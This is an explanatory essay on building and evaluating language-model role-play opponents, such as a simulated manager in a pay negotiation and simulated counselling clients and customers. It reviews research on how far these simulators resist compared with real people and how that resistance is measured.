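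In most training, both sides know that the situation is invented, and this affects the learner too. Stokoe (2013), in *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk*, compared the openings of real police interviews with those of training interviews. Officers did broadly the same things in both, such as identifying everyone present, but in training they did them in a more elaborate or exaggerated way so that an assessor could see them. They also did some things in training that never occurred in real interviews. Stokoe and colleagues summarise a later study of the same recordings, which found that actors and real suspects also answered questions differently. However, the officers had often worded the questions differently, so the actors were not responsible for the whole difference.

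Similar work on doctors includes Atkins's *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play* (2018), which compared simulated and actual consultations in British general practice. Stokoe and colleagues cite her as finding differences of the same kind. They also cite a 2009 paper by de la Croix and Skelton for the point that a trainee's mark is at stake in a role-play, whereas somebody's health is at stake in a real consultation. In a 2016 article, *Simulated consultations*, Atkins and others warn that candidates may earn high marks for "a credible appearance" of professional communication.

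The same could happen to Dana. If the chatbot grades each answer, as it did with the prompt Fortune tried, she may learn to recite all her reasons for the grader, even though a real manager would interrupt her after the first.

A performance can also pass as real without being typical. Elias and colleagues planned to ask each doctor, about two months after the second visit, whether they had suspected an actor. That would catch a clumsy portrayal but could miss an atypical one, because each doctor meets only two of the actors, months apart. The differences between mystery shoppers and pet owners emerged from comparing dozens of calls. For the same reason, Dana's feeling that Martin sounds just like a manager is weak evidence that he behaves like one.

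### A checklist for Martin

The work on actors suggests three rules for checking a simulated manager. Every checklist item should be worded so that "yes" is the right answer, including items about what he keeps to himself. The total should exclude items that the conversation never tested. Accuracy to the scene and likeness to real managers should be scored separately.

Suppose Dana says that she has run a departed colleague's accounts since the spring and would like a salary of £55,000. Martin says, "It's a tight year. Three per cent is all I can sign off without going to the director." Dana mentions that her rent has gone up. He says he is sorry to hear it but can't set salaries by people's rent. She then points out that hiring someone for those accounts would cost far more than her £5,000 raise. "That's a really strong argument, and thank you for putting it so clearly," he replies. "I'll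 take it to her by Friday."

| What Martin should do | Did he? |
|---|---|
| Refuse or stall when Dana first asks | Yes |
| Offer no more than £51,500 on his own authority | Yes |
| Keep his limit to himself until she asks what he can approve | No |
| Keep quiet about the director until she asks who else decides | No |
| Stay unmoved by her rent | Yes |
| Give ground when she raises the cost of a second hire | Yes |
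| Promise no more than to take her case to the director | Yes |
| Grow curter the third time she makes the same point | Not tested |
| End the meeting the fifth time, or if she threatens to go over his head | Not tested |

Martin gets five out of seven, or 71 per cent. He loses two points because he told Dana in his first reply that his limit is 3 per cent and that the director decides the rest, which she was supposed to find out by asking. Under Tamblyn's scoring, he would get seven out of seven, because both facts are correct and a correct fact counts however it comes out.

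His thanks at the end belong in the separate score for likeness. They seem too warm for this Martin, but Stokoe and colleagues point out that close study of talk often contradicts common-sense ideas of how people act in conversation. Until there are recordings of real pay discussions to compare him with, the rater can note the thanks but should not take marks off for them.

Two people who did not write the scene should score the transcript separately. It is also safer not to have the model that played Martin mark Dana. Tamblyn had actors score films of the same students, and the least accurate actors gave marks about three points higher than the most accurate. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but keeping the role-playing and marking separate takes little extra work.

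One conversation is too few to judge Martin by. The third actor's habit in the ectopic pregnancy case is clear only because the researchers filmed her six times. If Martin gives away his limit in one run out of six, Dana may have been unlucky. But if he does it in all six, she should first check the scene she wrote, which states his limit but has no instruction to keep it secret.

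## Building an opponent that resists

If Martin reveals his limit in every run, Dana can add a sentence telling him not to. Extra instructions are the quickest and cheapest way to make a simulated opponent tougher. Designers with more time or money can have software check each reply against a set of rules, give the character private aims and a state of mind that changes during the talk, or train a model on conversations in which people resist.

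### Telling the model not to settle

*Instructors as Innovators* (Mollick and Mollick, 2024) includes a negotiation prompt for teachers to adapt, with a pay rise among its sample scenarios. The model starts as a friendly mentor who asks about the student's experience, then plays the other side. The prompt includes the lines "Do not be too quick to settle or make a compromise" and "Not every negotiation can be successful".

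An instruction like this takes a minute to write, but it doesn't define "too quick". Under the same prompt, the model must also push the student toward a decision after six turns. A simulated manager could refuse five times, split the difference on the sixth and still follow every instruction. Dana would learn that persistence works, whatever she says. She can detect this by running the scene twice, once with her best arguments and once with only complaints about her rent. If Martin settles at about the same point both times, her arguments are making no difference.

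Mollick and Mollick warn that models don't always follow directions and that the same set-up can give one student a hard opponent and another an easy one. They advise teachers to test a prompt many times, including as a student who argues or refuses to play along.

Adjectives in the character description sometimes have no effect. In *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), 25 counselling experts described patients for GPT-4 to play. Some experts called their patient "reluctant" or "not talkative", but GPT-4 did not play them that way.

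A numerical setting can fail in the same way. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that described a client and set the client's receptivity, or openness to the counsellor, from 1 to 5. Expert judges rated how receptive the client seemed, giving an average of 5.0 when the setting was 1, 4.3 when it was 3, and 5.0 when it was 5. The model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

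Newer models can produce plenty of resistance if the prompt describes it in detail. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 definitions of five kinds of resistance, worked examples and an instruction to decide from the context whether to cooperate. The model resisted in 36 per cent of its replies, but getting it to resist at the right moments was harder.

### Checking each reply against rules

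Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026) describes simulated clients that a Stanford team built for novice therapists. Ryan Louie, one of the researchers, explains that a novice can't practise open questions on a client who discloses everything at once. The team worked with therapists to write rules for each client, such as "don't disclose too much at the start". The software checks every reply against the rules and replaces any reply that breaks them.

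The team developed this method earlier, in *Roleplay-doh*. An expert chats with a simulated patient and praises, criticises or rewrites its replies. A language model turns each comment into a general rule, such as that the patient should respond to encouragement with hesitation. The 25 experts created 123 rules this way, and the rules for 14 of their patients called for mistrust or hesitation about seeking help.

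Adding the rules to the prompt didn't work well enough. In pilot tests, 55 of GPT-4's 276 replies broke a rule or didn't fit the conversation. Sometimes GPT-4 had too many rules to satisfy at once. At other times it applied a rule in the wrong situation, for example by showing hesitation about encouragement nobody had offered.

Louie and colleagues therefore had the model split each rule into yes-or-no questions and add some of its own about whether the reply made sense. The model selects the questions that apply to a draft reply, answers them and rewrites the draft if any answer is no. Suppose Martin has a rule to stay firm when Dana flatters him. The model checks whether she has flattered him and, if she has, whether his reply stays firm. On 40 turns where GPT-4 had gone wrong, expert judges thought the checked reply followed the rules better in 35 per cent and worse in 5 per cent. They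 saw no difference in the rest.

The rules made patients more convincing, but apparently not much harder. Experts who had written the rules rated these patients one point higher on a seven-point scale than patients built from a description alone for how well they captured the difficulty of real cases. Five of the experts also read transcripts without knowing which patients had rules. They found the patients with rules more authentic, but rated how far they challenged the counsellor at only 2.35 out of 7, compared with 2.13 for patients without rules, a difference that could be chance.

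This kind of failure is visible only in the whole transcript. Each of Martin's replies may obey every rule and still move him a little closer to agreeing. Software that checks one reply at a time won't catch this unless it has a rule that compares his current position with his starting one.

### Giving the opponent something to protect

A real manager resists because he has something to lose, and a designer can write down what that is. In *SoCRATES*, each party to a dispute has a private profile with an objective, a fallback if the talks fail and a starting position on every topic. Each also has 100 points, divided unevenly among the topics according to how much each topic matters. Before each line of speech, the model writes a one- or two-sentence thought that the other side never sees. The software shows these thoughts to the model again on later turns.

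Martin might get 45 points for staying within his budget, 35 for not having to approach the director and 20 for keeping Dana. This gives him a reason to prefer some concessions to others. He could readily offer to review her pay in the autumn, which would lose him few points, while refusing to discuss a figure today.

Private aims give the model something to be consistent with, but they don't guarantee that it behaves like a person who has them. *SoCRATES* tested its characters only for emotional reactivity. Annotators compared pairs of conversations and tried to pick the negotiator with the more volatile setting. They were right in 87 per cent of pairs when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the negotiators and in 70 per cent when a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The setting clearly changes how the model talks, but the test didn't compare the model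 with volatile people. Dana would also need software to remove any thoughts she asked Martin to write down, because an ordinary chat window would show them to her.

Yang and colleagues go further and use software to control when a simulated client can change his mind. The client begins by denying that he has a problem. He starts to recognise it only if the counsellor mentions the particular reason that would motivate him. He then hesitates, and will discuss a plan only after the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs that hold him back.

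The software also chooses what kind of reply comes next, such as a denial, an accusation or a piece of information. It averages two sets of probabilities. The language model estimates one from the conversation so far, and the other comes from clients at the same stage with the same receptivity in 86 recorded sessions. If the chance of a denial is 10 per cent in the first set and 50 per cent in the second, the client denies the problem 30 per cent of the time. When a reply needs a fact about the client, the software selects only the relevant one, so he doesn't reveal the rest.

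The receptivity setting worked in this system, with judges giving average ratings of 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3 to clients set to 1, 3 and 5. The clients also took longer to persuade. By the 20th turn, counsellors had motivated 69 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent of clients that had only a profile in the prompt and 48 per cent of those in the recordings. However, the recordings are demonstration videos in which actors play the clients, so they show how teachers of counselling think a client behaves.

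These clients can get stuck in denial, however sensible the conversation is, if the counsellor never mentions the right reason, and the simulated counsellors often gave up. A Martin built this way might agree to see the director only after Dana mentions the cost of a second hire. If she says instead that nobody else could take on those accounts before the summer, a real manager might well see the point, but a check that matches reasons too literally wouldn't count it. A sign of this problem is that a good argument, close to one on the list, gets the same answer as a bad one.

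### Training a model to resist

All of these methods add instructions or software to a model trained to be helpful. Liu and colleagues instead changed the model itself, training ResistClient, a simulated counselling client, to resist at particular moments and to work out a motive before it replies.

The team began with 1,849 counselling sessions in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 summarised each client under five headings: the problem, what made the client vulnerable to it, what set it off, what keeps it going and what helps. Four professional counsellors checked 200 of these profiles and at first approved 53 per cent. After the team revised the instructions, the counsellors approved 82 per cent.

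DeepSeek then searched each session for triggers, meaning counsellor remarks that this client would probably resist. Direct advice might provoke someone with a strong need for control, and a question about a painful conflict might lead a habitual avoider to change the subject. Where DeepSeek found a trigger, it rewrote the client's reply and adjusted up to three later turns to fit. In the rewritten reply, the client might try to take over the conversation, become upset, challenge the counsellor's competence or avoid the question.

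The client might also agree politely without engaging, which Liu and colleagues call compliant resistance. A manager who says "leave it with me" and never mentions the matter again does much the same. Compliant resistance was the most common kind in the finished data, and attempts to take control were the rarest. The researchers attribute this pattern to Chinese norms of harmony and deference, so simulating a British manager might require a different mix. In all, 1,761 sessions included resistance, with at most one main episode each.

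Training had two stages. In the first, supervised stage, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to reproduce the client's replies in the rewritten sessions, along with the type of reaction and the reason for it. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model wrote three answers for each turn, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer had four parts: a reflection on the client's profile, a reading of the situation, a decision about how to react, and the reply. The counsellors scored every part from 0 to 5 and gave a fifth score for how well the reply carried out the decision.

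If the five scores are r₁ to r₅, the rewards for the four parts are r₁, r₂, r₃ + r₅ and r₄ + r₅. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group of answers. It then credits every word with the rewards for its own part and all later parts, so a reflection that leads to a good reply is also rewarded. If the client decides to challenge the counsellor but then thanks her warmly, the reply may sound natural and earn a high r₄, but the low r₅ reduces the reward for both the decision and the reply. Training like this could discourage Martin from praising Dana's openness while saying no.

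### How well ResistClient chooses its moments

To test the result, Liu and colleagues replayed 100 of the rewritten sessions, keeping the counsellor's lines fixed and having each model supply the client's replies. Precision is the share of a model's resistant replies that came at points where resistance was appropriate according to the rewritten session. Recall is the share of those appropriate points at which the model resisted.

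| Model | Precision | Recall | Resistant replies per 100 | Misplaced per 100 | Missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 36.5% | 48.5% | 45 | 29 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.3% | 62.9% | 36 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised training | 63.5% | 73.9% | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| ResistClient | 70.4% | 79.0% | 38 | 11 | 7 |

The last two columns follow from the other three. Multiplying a model's precision by its rate of resistance gives the well-placed replies, and dividing those by its recall gives the rate of resistance in the rewritten sessions, which is 34 replies in 100 for every model.

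The untrained Qwen3-8B resisted too often, and its timing was little better than chance. A client who resisted at random in 45 replies out of 100 would have a precision of 34 per cent and a recall of 45 per cent. GPT-5.1 resisted at nearly the right rate, but two in five of its resistant replies came at the wrong time. The training mainly improved timing, and most of that gain came from the supervised stage.

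The standard for good timing here comes largely from DeepSeek, which took real counselling sessions and replaced some of the clients' reactions with resistance it wrote. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that public collections leave out resistance for ethical and privacy reasons. That may be so, but then nobody knows how often the missing clients resisted. The figure of 34 in 100 reflects the rewriting rules. ResistClient also had an advantage over GPT-5.1 because it had trained on sessions written by DeepSeek. The researchers do not report keeping the 100 test sessions out of its training data.

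The counsellors checked DeepSeek's labels. Their agreement with it on the type of reaction was only 0.58 at first, partly because DeepSeek had labelled ordinary cooperation as compliant resistance. Agreement rose to 0.72 after revisions. But the same four counsellors checked the data, scored the training answers and rated the finished model, so their high ratings for ResistClient partly show that it had learned what they liked.

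### Difficulty and fidelity

Liu and colleagues also compared ResistClient with three earlier simulators in full conversations with the same AI counsellor. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024) gives a language model an account of the patient's beliefs and coping habits, which trainees try to work out. *AnnaAgent* (2025) changes the client's emotions and complaints during a session and draws on a memory of earlier sessions. The third was Yang and colleagues' system, restricted to the lowest three of its five receptivity levels.

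| Simulator | Cooperative replies | Average turns | Realism, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PATIENT-Ψ* | 87.9% | 11.2 | 1.87 |
| *AnnaAgent* | 78.6% | 12.7 | 1.95 |
| Yang and colleagues | 62.3% | 16.7 | 2.01 |
| ResistClient | 60.8% | 17.9 | 2.39 |

ResistClient was the most difficult client, though only slightly more so than the one from Yang and colleagues. Its low cooperation rate is not evidence for or against its fidelity, because the researchers give no rate for real clients. If real clients cooperate in 80 per cent of their replies, *AnnaAgent* is the closest match of the four. The four counsellors who rated realism favoured ResistClient, but they had helped to train it.

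A further experiment offers better evidence that ResistClient responds to what counsellors say. It talked to eight AI counsellors and resisted in 38 to 52 per cent of its replies, depending on the counsellor. It resisted least with the two that human raters judged most effective, and most with the two they judged least effective. The raters could see the resistance and may have marked counsellors down for it, but a client that resisted at a fixed rate would not have produced such a spread.

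One published conversation shows this responsiveness. The client, who is exhausted by work, grew up believing that strong people cope alone. She talks freely until the counsellor suggests asking for help, and then says the counsellor may not understand her situation. When the counsellor acknowledges how hard she has worked, she opens up again. Even so, *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) criticises ResistClient for focusing on the client's side with too little two-way interaction, and proposes a client whose resistance develops from both its beliefs and the counsellor's actions.

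Training has since spread beyond counselling. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test other AI systems. Its developers trained it on human conversations and taught it to show 13 patterns of behaviour at fitting moments. AI agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5, even when tested with nine simulated users that were new to both groups. The choice of practice partner evidently affects what an agent learns, though this test didn't involve real people.

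The main obstacle to training an opponent for pay talks is the lack of data. A designer would need recordings of many managers turning people down, or would have to ask a model to invent the refusals, as Liu and colleagues did.

### When the opponent is too hard

Attempts to stop a model from giving in can overcorrect and make it randomly hostile. In the version of *AnnaAgent* that Liu and colleagues tested, the software attached a randomly chosen emotional state to each turn, whatever the counsellor had just said. A Martin built this way might snap at Dana when she says good morning and stay calm when she threatens to resign, so she couldn't learn from his temper which of her remarks had provoked it.

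Another is repetitive refusal. Liu and colleagues found that Yang and colleagues' client tended to repeat itself when its receptivity was low, as Martin would if he answered every argument by mentioning the budget.

Resistance can also be varied and well written but come at the wrong moments, as it did with the untrained Qwen3-8B. Giving a character a fixed style can also cause this problem. *PatientAct* (2026) points out that a client with a "resistant" style resists an empathic therapist as much as they would a dismissive one. Real clients may talk freely about their sleep while avoiding their childhood, and what they are willing to discuss changes as trust grows. Similarly, Martin could be frank about the team's workload from the start but guarded about money until Dana asks a good question.

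Common measures of difficulty reward all these faults. A client who answered everything with "I don't see the point" would have a cooperation rate of zero, and its sessions would probably run to the 50-turn limit. Liu and colleagues also measure coherence, as the average similarity between each client reply and the one before. Identical replies would score a perfect 1, against 0.73 for ResistClient. This useless client would beat ResistClient on every automatic measure in the comparison.

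### A fuller scene for Martin

Dana can borrow from most of these methods without any software. The scene below gives Martin a private limit, reasons that would persuade him and a condition for ending the talk. It asks the model to write Martin's lines because Louie and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less likely to slip back into sounding like an assistant when asked for the patient's next reply than when told to be the patient.

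> Write Martin's side of a meeting about pay. I am Dana, who works for him. I earn £50,000 and want £55,000. Since the spring I have also run the accounts of a colleague who left. Each time I speak, write only what Martin says next, in one to three sentences. He does not coach me, praise the way I argue or suggest what I should say.
>
> **What he wants.** Martin wants to get through the year without asking the director for money. He can approve up to £51,500 himself but would rather approve nothing. Only the director can go higher. If we don't agree, my pay stays the same, and he worries a little that I will look for another job.
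>
> **What he keeps to himself.** He gives his limit only if I ask what he can approve. He mentions the director only if I ask who else decides. If I just ask whether there is any flexibility, he says money is tight.
>
> **What changes his position.** He has not thought about what it would cost to hire someone for the extra accounts. If I raise this, in whatever words, he stops refusing outright and asks a sceptical question about it. If I answer well, or offer to write the case for him, he agrees to take it to the director by a date we settle. He cannot promise the result. If I explain the extra work but never mention the hiring cost, he offers at most £51,000, or £51,500 if I press him.
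>
> **What does not change his position.** He is not swayed by my rent, my feelings about being undervalued, or a confident or friendly tone. He answers these politely.
>
> **How it ends.** He is civil while I bring up new points and curt the third time I repeat one. If I make the same point a fifth time, or threaten to go over his head, he says he has another meeting and leaves. Then write MEETING OVER and nothing more.

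The phrase "in whatever words" should keep Martin from getting stuck when Dana makes the right point in an unexpected way. His sceptical question makes her defend her argument about the cost of a second hire, so just mentioning it isn't enough to win his agreement. The offer of £51,000 gives him a step between flat refusal and agreement.

If Dana writes the instructions herself, she will know all of Martin's secrets. Mollick and Mollick suggest giving students a custom chatbot so that the instructions don't "give away the game". A friend could set one up for Dana, change the limit and choose what Martin cares about. If he worries about precedent, for example, the argument that persuades him might be that nobody else on the team has taken over a departed colleague's work.

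The counting is probably the weakest part of the scene, because a model can lose track of how often Dana has made a point. Someone building a product could have software keep the count and add it to the prompt each turn. The same software could block any draft in which Martin offers more than £51,500 on his own authority.

Before she relies on the scene, Dana should play three short meetings and check that Martin reacts as written. She can use her best argument in one, talk only about her rent in another and threaten to go over his head in the third.

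## Measuring how much it resists compared with real people

Dana can tell from three short meetings whether Martin follows the scene she wrote, but not whether real managers would refuse her as often as he does. To find that out, a tester needs to have people play Martin's part as well, give them and the model the same instructions and the same conversation partner, and count how often each refuses, disputes a point or walks out.

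The partner is harder to keep constant than the instructions. Dana would tire, learn from earlier meetings and word her request differently each time. A tester could replace her with an AI employee who asks a hundred real managers for a rise, then asks the simulated Martin a hundred times. In this free-running test, the model plays the whole conversation, so if Martin reveals his limit in his first reply, the mistake affects the rest of it.

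The comparison needs a fairly large number of meetings. Suppose, as before, that 70 per cent of real managers refuse and 40 per cent of simulated ones do. With 20 meetings on each side, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 30-point gap runs from about 1 point to 59. With 100 on each side, it runs from 17 to 43.

### Customers played by people and by models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, with customers instead of managers. In it, 451 people played airline passengers and shoppers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service AI. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the facts needed to pursue it. Three separate groups of people each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations, always with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent.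 Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

The people were much blunter than GPT-4o. About 29 per cent of their turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked the air-purifier customer for a name and ZIP code, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

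The person and GPT-4o also reacted differently when the agent got something wrong. In a task about changing a flight, the person answered "No" to a request for confirmation and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking. Across all the tasks, GPT-4o proposed a change of plan in 19.1 per cent of its turns, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. People used more accusatory language than any of the models.

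### From word counts to a score

To turn such counts into a score, Zhou and colleagues used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, or Dice score. If M is the model's rate for some behaviour and H is the human rate, the score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its turns and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The score is 100 when the two rates are equal. A model that was polite in 4.8 per cent of its turns would also score about 48, so you can't tell from the score whether a model is too polite or not polite enough.

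The score causes more trouble when applied to refusals. If real managers refuse in 70 meetings out of 100, a Martin who refuses in 40 scores 73 and a Martin who refuses in all 100 scores 82, although both differ from the real managers by 30 meetings. But the tester could just as well count agreements, and then the Martin who refuses in 40 meetings scores 67 and the one who always refuses scores 0. Anyone reporting a Dice score for an opponent should therefore give the raw rates too.

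Zhou and colleagues averaged the Dice scores within each of four dimensions of behaviour and added two other measures, calibration and evaluation. For calibration, they sorted the tasks by difficulty, found the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator at each level, and averaged the gaps. Evaluation compares how people and models answered a survey about the agent's service. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

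| Part of the index | What it compares | People with one another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, variety | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusation, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
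| Calibration | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 93.1 | 87.8 | 66.9 |
| Evaluation | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| **Index** | | **92.9** | **76.0** | **70.9** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 models. In the paper's appendix, the figure for people is 92.7 because the appendix uses different calibration errors from the main results. GPT-5.1's error is 0.331 in the main results but 0.172 in the appendix, which would raise its index to 73.5. Differences of two or three points between models therefore deserve little attention.

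### How much of the index is about resistance

Communication style and the survey account for nearly two-thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. On reaction to errors, which is closer to resistance, the model is only about 6 points behind. Pushback is one of five measures in one of the index's six parts, so it makes up a thirtieth of the index. Pushback, emotional language and accusatory language together make up about 14 per cent. The style measures include how often the customer uses a dash. A simulated customer could therefore gain several points by writing shorter, plainer messages while remaining just as easy to satisfy.

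The measures of resistance are also crude. Software detected pushback by searching for phrases such as "are you sure?" and "you already asked". The passenger who wrote "Wrong reservation" was plainly resisting but used neither phrase. To measure reaction to errors, the software counted words in every turn without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

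Word counts would work even worse for Martin. "Let's look at this again in the spring" is a refusal with no negative or angry words, while "I'm frustrated that I can't do more for you" is emotional and may come just before a concession. The tester needs someone to label what Martin did in each turn. A language model can do this if people check a sample of its labels.

### Success as a sign of an easy opponent

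A simpler test is how often the other side gets what it wants. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues concluded that simulators put agents in "easy mode". For Martin, the measure would be how often Dana leaves with a promise to take her case to the director.

A success rate is only as reliable as the rule used to define success. τ-bench checks whether the final state of a database matches the expected one. The people who had played the customers judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

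A customer can also be easy to serve without giving in. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Lost in Simulation* and read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people, who misunderstood the task or did only part of it, and for 40.0 per cent of those with simulators. Some of the simulators' apparent softness may therefore be accuracy, such as giving the right order number the first time.

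A low success rate can also mislead. The agent succeeded less often with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues thought this was because these models were worse at following complicated instructions. Similarly, if Martin forgets what Dana has asked for, he will seldom grant it, even though he isn't resisting.

### Errors that cancel out

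Seshadri and colleagues also showed how an average can hide large errors. They ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the customer and the agent, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50 per cent.

The agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with participants in the United States. This was close to its overall rate with simulated customers because the simulators made some tasks too hard and others too easy, and the errors largely cancelled. The calibration error, which is the average gap across the levels of difficulty, was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0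 per cent of the time with people.

Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. If the agent's true chance of success on a task is 20 per cent, it will fail all five runs about one time in three, and the task will be classed as impossible. A tester who sorts Dana's requests by how hard Martin makes them should use one set of runs for sorting and a fresh set for the comparison.

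The calibration error also depended on who the participants were. It was 11.7 for white speakers of Standard American English, who had a success rate of 50.6 per cent, and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, who had a success rate of 39.4 per cent. Simulated customers were again too polite, using polite words in 39.2 per cent of their turns, compared with 19.9 per cent for people. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use such words sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for the Black participants and rose by 2.4 for the white ones. A tester therefore has to decide which group Martin should represent before adjusting him, because a change that makes him more like one group can make him less like another.

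The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgrades the model behind a practice tool may therefore make the opponent easier or harder without changing the scene.

### Clients who reach solutions too soon

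Customers want the agent to succeed, so they have little reason to resist. Counselling clients are closer to Martin, because many are reluctant to say what is wrong. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2025) compared 64 text sessions in which a fellow student played the client with 74 in which a model, Mixtral 8x7B, did. The student clients and the model worked from the same case studies. A trained classifier labelled every sentence by its function.

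| Share of the client's sentences | Student clients | Model clients |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and clarifying the problem | 59.07% | 45.47% |
| Working on solutions | 10.67% | 17.63% |
| Closing formalities | 5.95% | 11.95% |

Part of the difference comes from the model's long goodbyes, which reduce the share of everything else. But even without the closing formalities, the student clients spent 63 per cent of their sentences on the problem and 11 per cent on solutions, against 52 and 20 per cent for the model. Rudolph and colleagues attribute this to the model readily disclosing the problems in its prompt, which lets the conversation move on to solutions sooner. If the model played Martin this way, he would explain the budget process in his second reply and spend the rest of the meeting helping Dana plan her application.

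The counsellors also behaved differently. With student clients, 23.20 per cent of their sentences steered or structured the conversation, compared with 12.17 per cent with the model. They may have had less need to manage a client who kept to the point, in which case the model gave them less practice at it. However, the counsellors were not the same people in both sets of sessions. Some of those who met the model came from a different course at another university, and the model sessions ran on a different platform, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the model caused.

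The classifier also had no separate category for resistance at the level the researchers analysed. A client who talks at length about a problem may be exploring it or avoiding a decision. A student playing a client for a classmate may be more cooperative than a real client, so the gap between the model and real clients could be larger than these figures show.

### Instructions to be difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by describing them to GPT-5-mini and asking it to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, they used a new prompt to ask it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

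| | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Score for reaction to errors | | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite, as intended, but it was now twice as hesitant as people. It also used fewer emotional words, despite the instruction to show frustration, and its calibration got worse. The experiment tested one model on 50 tasks, but later results are consistent with it.

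*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) reused the 495 human conversations and scored simulators on only the four behavioural dimensions. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the usual prompt scored 57.1. When a language model wrote ten personalities for each task, the score fell to 48.9. In a separate test on retail tasks, personalities written this way raised the score from 35.1 to 37.2.

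An automated search worked much better. Software repeatedly generated personalities, ran conversations with them, compared the results with the human ones and rewrote the program that generated the personalities. This raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score to 74.5, compared with 93.4 for people. The search had replaced general words such as "terse" with specific instructions such as "answer only one requested field at a time". For Dana, likewise, "Give one reason per reply and don't explain the process" is likely to work better than "be guarded". Some of the gain is to be expected, however, because the search was rewarded for matching the same features that the index measures.

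*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) also tests four ready-made kinds of difficult customer, and only some of them made the simulator more like real people. Their scores for likeness to people averaged 63.2 on airline tasks and 68.7 on retail tasks, below the ordinary simulator's 67.5 and 72.0. The emotional customer scored lower than the ordinary one on both, while the customer who wrote in fragments scored higher, at 72.0 and 79.6.

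### Whether better models are better opponents

Zhou and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 4.5 Haiku, and from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the GPT family, more capable models tended to be better simulators. In the Claude and Gemini families, greater capability did not reliably help. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 58.4. One plausible reason is that training a model to be a better assistant doesn't reward it for being curt, forgetful or suspicious.

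By late 2026 these models were old, and Seshadri's GPT-4o and Rudolph's Mixtral were even older. Of the newer tests, *MIMESIS* comes closest to a replication. Its specially trained simulator did better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the parts of the index that cover behaviour and outcomes.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of conversations with the newer general-purpose simulators. *MIMESIS* compares this with 63.6 per cent with people, the same figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from their experiment, some of the roughly 20-point gap may be due to the better agent rather than to simulated customers resisting less than real ones.

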